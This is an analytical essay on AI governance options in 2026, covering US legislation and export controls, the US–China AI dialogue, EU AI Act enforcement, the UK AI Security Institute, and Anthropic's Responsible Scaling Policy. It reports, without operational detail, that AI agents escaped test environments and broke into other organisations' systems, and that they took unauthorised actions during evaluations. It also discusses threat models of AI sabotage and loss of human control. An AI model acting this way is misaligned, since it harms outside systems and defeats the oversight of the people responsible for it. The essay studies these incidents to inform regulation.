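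Sponsors can try to win that support with concessions. Pillsbury, another law firm, describes a bipartisan discussion draft from around the time of the June order that would set up a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws. Companies that dislike following many different state rules might accept more federal oversight in exchange. But those state rules would stop applying even if the federal ones turned out to be weak.

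### What Anthropic wants the government to do

Companies also ask governments to do things that companies can't. The most detailed list is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that accompanied the company's draft law.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 he thought strict laws would have been premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Using Anthropic's own safety framework as an example, he says that a company that fixes a list of requirements in advance may end up devoting 95% of its compliance effort to ones that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A legislature takes much longer to amend a law than a company takes to rewrite its own framework. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results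 and to report serious incidents.

He now thinks the risks are clear enough to go further, and his model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Developers of models above some threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test them for four dangers:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automation of AI research that could speed up the other three

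The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four dangers, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. A government agency could run the tests, as could private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

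Anthropic could do much of this alone, but it can't make its competitors do the same, and that limit matters most to a company that is only slightly ahead.

Some of Amodei's other requests are further from anything a company could do. He wants the government to track job losses using data that companies don't have, and to fund wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when somebody has to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he suggests long-term income support, perhaps paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The essay gives no rates. He also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and a coalition of democracies that would share them among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

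### Queues, China and regulatory capture

A mandatory review could create a queue. If a testing office can finish two reviews a month and developers submit three models a month, the backlog grows by one model each month. After a year, a newly submitted model would wait six months for its review to start. In the same essay, Amodei makes a similar complaint about medicine. He says drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that a surge of new drugs invented with AI would overwhelm it. A new AI regulator may not cope any better.

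He would presumably answer that the threshold limits reviews to a few models, and that private testers can add staff faster than a government agency. The first point is convincing as long as the threshold rises with the industry's computing power, because otherwise ordinary models will eventually cross it. If testers are private, developers may pick the most lenient one. A deadline like the one in Rep. Gottheimer's bill would also prevent an endless queue, but only by letting some models through without a review.

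Trump's worry about China applies more strongly to a mandatory review. If American developers have to wait and Chinese developers don't, the US loses some of its lead. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead, and officials disagree about that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he's right, and the chip gap keeps Chinese models well behind too, a month of testing would use up little of that lead. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that case the objection is stronger, though a 30-day delay still seems small compared with the time it takes to develop a new model.

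In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in pursuit of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The suspicion has some basis. A large company can afford testers and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic's draft law would override some state laws and set a high bar for blocking a model. Restrictions on chips for China also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

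But the draft's review duties would fall only on the largest developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic also backed state transparency laws that other companies could have used against it. Its motives matter less than the draft's terms, which anyone can read. Congress could keep the mandatory tests but drop the override of state laws and lower the bar for blocking a model.

Capture is more likely to come later, through the regulator's staff. If only the developers understand the tests, the regulator will have to borrow their employees and rely on their explanations. Better funding for CAISI would make capture less likely, so people who worry about capture have a reason to support that funding even if they oppose the licence.

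### Controlling chip exports

The US government has used its power over chip exports far more than its other powers over AI. It first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and can tighten the rules without a vote in Congress. On 16 November 2026, after allegations that a data-centre operator in Singapore had diverted Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department added rules against smuggling and barred Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in other countries' data centres. Congress was far slower to act on a law for AI testing.

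The US government can write rules on chips more easily than it can enforce them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Roughly 40% of that computing power would therefore depend on whether American officials can find out who is using computers in third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smuggling was taking place.

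*China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that the new rules have slowed some Chinese models. They have also given Chinese companies another reason to stop depending on the US. Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. If those chips become good enough, the US will have used up the power that export controls give it.

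The controls also need consent from abroad. The Dutch company ASML makes some of the most important equipment for producing advanced chips, and Washington can put pressure on the Netherlands but can't issue Dutch export licences. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that export controls were for his own country to decide and that a US bill to tighten restrictions on such equipment should not pass, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report based on the South China Morning Post.

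The administration has been divided over chip restrictions. Bessent voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then played them down. Chinese companies can still buy Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence, though Bessent says they have ordered few.

Chip controls may not make AI safer. In the model of the race from the previous section, a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 gave a 40% chance of disaster. If controls widen the lead to 0.4, the chance falls to 20%. But if China sees the controls as an attack and enmity rises to 0.7, the chance is about 43%, slightly worse than with no controls. With these numbers, the controls help as long as enmity stays below about 0.67. Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, but the example is a reason to think that chip controls and talks with China can work well together, since the talks may keep enmity down while the controls preserve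 the lead.

### What China can do

China already requires something close to the licence that Trump's order rules out. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, separate rules have required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file's data.

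The Chinese government designed these rules largely to control information. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so officials who review a chatbot have to check what it says about politics. That doesn't prepare them to judge whether a model could take over a power grid. The Measures also exempt AI that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could use a dangerous model in-house without an assessment. Still, China already has a legal procedure that companies are used to following. It could add tests for hacking or biological weapons to its existing assessment, while the US would have to create an assessment first.

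DeepSeek and other large Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, including a commitment to test their models for weaknesses. It is hard to tell how voluntary these commitments are, because the government can refuse to let a company launch its product.

Beijing is beginning to treat its own models as sensitive exports. It has proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to A News. It is also active in writing technical standards, which can shape products in other countries without a treaty. China's market regulator says it has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 general and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities, according to the state-run Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. The regulator is counting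 its own work, and the number of standards is weak evidence of how many companies follow them.

China's government faces different constraints from Washington. No opposition party can block a law, and companies can't easily campaign against it. The shortage of chips is a bigger constraint, because a government that wants its developers to catch up with less computing power has a strong reason not to make them wait for tests as well.

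China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. In late November it instead extended its pause on those restrictions, even though its Commerce Ministry said that the new US rules broke an understanding between the two presidents. Domestic politics can constrain a one-party government too, though the constraints are harder to see from outside. Hindustan Times partly attributes China's restraint to them. Xi Jinping expects to win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027 and is purging senior officials, so a stable relationship with the US suits him.

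### The US–China dialogue

Neither government can control what the other's developers do, which is the main reason for them to talk. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start talks on AI safety. Former US officials argued that the talks would also show Washington how advanced and how vulnerable China's AI was (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On that view, the talks would be useful even to US officials who don't trust China.

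The first exchange took place in New York in September, alongside trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, with the next exchange due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The US calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls it the China–US AI Dialogue.

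The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China's government would see an attack from the US and have to decide quickly whether it was deliberate. Something similar has already happened between friendly countries, when Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

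The American government can't give a timely warning, though, unless it knows about the accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. The June order doesn't require anyone to report incidents, so the hotline depends on the power to compel information, which only Congress can make lasting. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

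Chinese accounts of the planned agenda addressed some of these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed a shared way of grading risks and rules on which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and the consequences of failing to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is a sensible first step because it needs no new law in either country. But the US benchmark for hacking is classified, so the US may be least able to share the most useful tests.

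Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Without a written text, each side can later give its own version of what was agreed. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

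A treaty is much further off. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the US lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. McGuire suspects that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

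The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. It is unclear whether the session took place, since neither government seems to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss the dialogue in December, when they are due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

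## What can governments outside the United States and China do?

Most governments have to deal with AI models built abroad. They can't license a frontier developer in California or Hangzhou, or send inspectors to its offices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies the more influential of these governments, which it calls AI middle powers. The twenty jurisdictions host no frontier developer but matter as markets, as examples that neighbours copy, or as participants in international talks.

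Governments outside the United States and China can set conditions for selling in their markets, offer expertise that developers want, or join forces with other governments. The European Union is the best example of setting market conditions, and the United Kingdom is the best example of offering expertise. Joint action still consists mostly of proposals.

### Market access: the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks. Their developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some advanced models pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks,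 protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

1. The office can demand documents and information from the developer.
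2. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem. In the most extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding.

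The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, which owns Google, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

Companies can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. When Christoph wrote in May, Meta was the most prominent large developer that hadn't signed. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies for more information.

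The Code offers less legal protection than this might suggest. Under the Act, only an official European standard creates a presumption that a company complies, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. A recent amendment also removed the Commission's power to extend the Code to all companies. As Schwab and colleagues point out, the most detailed rules for advanced models therefore bind only the companies that signed the Code. Other companies must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

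### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The EU added 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies as enforcement began, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The figures aren't directly comparable because the 38 join an existing team. But Christoph judged in May that the office was significantly under-resourced, and recent changes to the law gave it more work, including supervising some AI products as well as the underlying models.

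The office can call on a 60-member Scientific Panel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but few people anywhere are qualified to evaluate a frontier model. The Commission gained the legal power to test models before it had built much of the ability to do so, and it has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

### What has the EU enforced so far?

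The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th.) One set covered security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

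A harder case had already begun in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

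The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October and sent more questions on 6 November. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

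In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the Act.

The EU may be unable to punish the developers for these incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes from a test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Experts doubt that it does, Hardwareluxx reports, while a Commission official thinks it could apply if the escape affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess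 risks properly during internal research. If neither argument works, the EU's powers will start too late for some of the most worrying incidents. Any rule that depends on market access has this weakness, because a developer can do a lot of damage before putting a model on the market.

### How much leverage does a market give?

EU rules have sometimes changed how companies behave worldwide, which people call the "Brussels effect". When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that this won't happen with AI, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe.

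They also cite a counterargument by Iradukunda (2025), who says that signatories will use the Code's safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive. Each argument seems right about different requirements. A company can limit a risk report to Europe, but if it makes its model safer during training, it will probably sell the safer model everywhere.

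How much a government can ask for also depends on how much compliance would cost the developer. Suppose a developer makes €10 billion a year in profit, including €2 billion from the EU (these numbers are invented). If the EU set a safety requirement that made the developer's model slower and cost it €3 billion a year worldwide, the developer would rather leave the EU. But if the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada account for another €2 billion and set the same requirement, leaving all five markets would cost €4 billion, so the developer would comply. If it could instead build a separate version for those markets for €1 billion, it would do that, and its model would be no safer elsewhere.

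Using its strongest power, withdrawing a model, would also harm the EU, because European businesses that rely on the model would lose it. McNeil notes that the EU already sees its dependence on American software as a vulnerability. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a penalty could lead to a wider dispute.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI in their own countries. Four months without a fine is weak evidence for his view. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, also produced no fines in its first year of enforcement against the largest ones, according to Christoph, yet companies took it more seriously once the Commission began asking questions.

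### Expertise: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK, which has a much smaller market than the EU, has built a government body that can test developers' models, but has not legally required developers to have them evaluated. This body, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

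The institute depends on developers' consent for access to unreleased models. Developers have some reasons to agree, since they get skilled testers who can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking, and a better relationship with a government that might regulate them later. But a developer can refuse, offer only a few days, or release the model before the tests are finished. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can warn the developer and ministers but can't order anyone to delay the release or fix the model. This limit is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that governments set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without giving it power to act on its findings.

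In July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents that took unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests. It recorded 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. Estimating how often agents misbehave would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, but the account is still useful evidence from someone other than the developer. Testing a model can itself cause an incident, so a government that wants to copy the institute needs people who can contain and monitor agents as well as people who can write tests.

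The institute's published approach also includes human uplift testing. These tests measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation in their sample, and only two mention this kind of test. One is the institute's, and the other is in the EU's Code of Practice.

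The EU has legal power over AI developers but few people to test their models. Working with the UK looks attractive because it has more testers, though little legal power of its own. But developers give the UK's AI Security Institute access voluntarily, and they might give less if its results could lead to an EU fine. The EU and UK could start by sharing test methods, which carries less of that risk than sharing results about a particular company's model.

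### Can middle powers act together?

Shared testing is the easiest kind of coalition because nobody has to give up any authority. Japan, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government institutes have already run joint tests. If five institutes each have enough staff for two evaluations a year, they can cover ten models by dividing the work, instead of all testing the same two. Each must trust the others' results, and sharing the work doesn't give any of them access to a model its developer wants to withhold.

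Pooled computing power could support this work, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. It is less useful for putting pressure on developers, who have their own data centres. The coalition would also get most of its chips from Nvidia, which is subject to American export controls.

Supply chains give a few countries a stronger form of leverage. The Netherlands could threaten to hold back ASML's chipmaking machines, which the whole industry needs. But restrictions on equipment affect future chip production, not the chips that developers already have. ASML would also lose sales, and it relies on American parts, so the United States could retaliate. This leverage belongs to individual countries with their own commercial interests, so Kenya and Brazil would gain it from a coalition with the Netherlands only if the Dutch were willing to use it for them.

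*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with only the US and China on its initial governing council. Other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" could join later, but the number of parties would preferably stay small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Most middle powers would therefore follow rules that the US and China wrote.

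Middle powers have been seeking a larger role. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and that three European organisations have asked EU leaders in an open letter to support it. The newsletter also summarises a *Financial Times* report that the EU has renewed its push for a global AI pact since Trump's party lost control of Congress. The EU is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects the work with Congress to take time.

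Earlier agreements suggest that signatures are easier to get than commitments. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and 18 countries signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but none had ratified it by March 2026. China also competes for members. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, so middle powers may end up in different camps.

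A broad coalition's most credible leverage is its combined market, as in the example of the five markets. To use it, the members would need the same enforceable requirement, and they are far from having one. Schwab and colleagues find that only 22% of the provisions in their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the model's developer. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in a South Korean law that covers both developers and businesses that deploy AI. (The paper's abstract uses a stricter count that includes only the EU.) The jurisdictions also define general-purpose AI differently, so one country's rules might cover a model that another's do not.

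Researchers at Chatham House, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, think serious coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. The summer's incidents crossed borders and prompted questions from regulators, but no common rule. A coalition might still be able to demand things that cost developers little, such as incident reports and outside tests. It probably couldn't make them stop training a more powerful model, because the expected profit from that model could easily exceed the value of the coalition's markets.

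### Grading governments

The World Internet Conference's index is an attempt to compare how prepared 24 countries are, including the US, China, middle powers and poorer countries. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it from S (the best) to D on 22 indicators in six groups. The table shows how often countries got an S or an A, which in the index's terms means they have "relatively stable arrangements".

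| Group of indicators | Share of S or A grades | Rarest arrangement in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to implement (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and running exercises across borders (7) |
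| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controlling deployment and reducing risks (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Countries do best on institutions and worse on the work those institutions are supposed to do. Two-thirds have stable arrangements for setting standards, but only a quarter have them for incident reporting. The 13 high-income countries do better overall than the rest. The three poorest countries in the sample (India, Egypt and Ethiopia) do about as well as the eight upper-middle-income ones, though three countries are too few to generalize from.

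The grades reflect practice as well as written rules. On the indicator for laws, for example, one AI-specific rule earns a B. For an A, the government must also have taken some regulatory action on a particular AI product, and an investigation is enough. An S requires binding duties for general-purpose models, several other kinds of rules and policies, and a penalty, ban or similar decision. Many other indicators require published test results or records of real incidents.

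The index measures capacity only loosely. It records whether a country has a safety institute and a dedicated budget, but not how big they are, so a government with three testers can get the same result as one with three hundred. EU laws count towards the results for France, Germany and Italy, even though officials in Brussels do much of the enforcement. A "no" means the researchers found no public evidence, which may put secretive governments at a disadvantage.

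The index is published without overall scores and with a warning not to read it as a ranking, so it can't show whether the UK's testers are worth more than the EU's legal powers. China is one of the countries graded, and Chinese institutions led much of the work, with a co-lead from Cambridge. The contributors include companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The index is more useful for identifying what a government may be missing than for judging which country is ahead.

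### What can a government with almost no technical staff do?

A government with two or three AI specialists should be careful about copying the most ambitious laws. Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, which requires staff who can judge whether an auditor is competent.

Governments outside the United States and China could start with procurement rules, because they already have power over what they buy. A contract can require the supplier to provide independent test results, report incidents promptly and let the government stop using the system without a penalty. A small country may buy too little to negotiate its own terms, but it can ask for those a larger government already has, which the developer can extend with little extra effort.

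Existing regulators can use similar rules. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year, as Schwab and colleagues describe. This extends ordinary supplier supervision to AI. The institutions arrange the reviews themselves, so the central bank doesn't need its own team of AI testers.

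Incident reporting is also fairly cheap if the duty falls on organisations that the government can reach, such as hospitals, banks and telephone companies. They could report to an existing cybersecurity office. This approach has limits, since a hospital may know that somebody broke into its computers without knowing that an AI agent did it. Even in the EU, a regulator with power over developers struggled to get an overall picture. Using the same reporting form as other countries would help, because an incident that looks minor in one country may be part of a pattern. The form should also cover near misses, which California and the EU don't require companies to report, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite.

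A small government can rely on others to test models. It could decide in advance that if the EU restricts a model, its own agencies will stop using it until an official has reviewed the reasons. That requires one competent official and a list of where the government uses AI. The main risk is that foreign testers look for the dangers that matter to them. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack in English may still help when someone asks in Amharic, and testers in London might miss this.

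The government also has to say whose tests it will accept. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 allow or require self-assessment, while only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions don't define a passing result. A rule that requires only "a safety test" would let a developer choose the test, run it and decide whether it had passed.

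## What can one AI company commit to on its own?

A frontier developer decides whether to train its next model and when to release it, and it can delay either without new legislation. Governments mostly have to influence those decisions from outside. But a company's promises cover only its own models, and a rival that makes no such promises may overtake it and win its customers.

Large developers usually set out their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. The RSP is especially useful here because, since February 2026, it has separated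 what Anthropic will do alone from what Anthropic thinks every developer should do.

### The original if-then design

The first version consisted of if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. For example, if tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If it couldn't put these safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

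Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, expecting to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

A company can easily promise expensive safeguards for models that don't exist yet, so the promise alone was weak evidence of what Anthropic would do. But it did have some effect inside the company. Anthropic built better filters because it needed them to comply with ASL-3, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP.

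### Why Anthropic gave up part of it

Anthropic had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it is difficult to persuade them when Anthropic isn't sure the threshold has been crossed.

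The higher safeguards were a bigger problem, because one company may be unable to provide them at any price. Anthropic's example is protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments. RAND, a research organisation, has graded levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, should stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic has the resources to buy better locks and give fewer employees access, but it lacks the capacity to collect intelligence on foreign spies.

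Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic uses both this argument and the fact that no company can reach SL5 alone to explain why it can't promise more. But any company could pause alone if it accepted the consequences, so only the SL5 argument shows that Anthropic would be unable to keep the promise.

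### What the policy contains now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds, each with a plan for the company and a more ambitious recommendation for the industry.

| What the AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
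| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying methods | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage important work, if it had harmful goals | Report on the AI's abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
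| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test the AI's goals and publish reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

The last column lists the measures Anthropic thinks are needed to keep catastrophic risks reliably low. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so its plan for the most capable models falls short of its own standard for safety.

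Three procedures are meant to make up for some of this. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The goals aren't hard commitments, but the company says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't meet it. In February, for example, it set a goal of becoming at least as good at bypassing its own filters on chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. The deadline was January 2027, and on 19 October the company announced that it had reached the goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outsiders can see that the announcement came before the deadline, but Anthropic did the comparison itself.

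Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any in-house models that could pose significantly greater risks. The company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also has to admit any significant risk they pose, even when its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic must get external review of one of these reports only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then gets a nearly complete copy and publishes its comments. This rule gives Anthropic a useful incentive to remove less, but readers of a fuller report still have to trust that Anthropic ran the tests properly.

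Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require a pause. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new weapons. In July it stopped promising the complete Risk Report to all regular staff and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Other regular staff get a version with minimal redactions.

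### Crossing the research threshold

The July revision also narrowed the definition of the research threshold. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year made training nine times as effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times as effective. Since July, the threshold doesn't count as met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have slowed much more without AI tools.

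Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. METR could see figures that the public couldn't. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help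 other developers speed up.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

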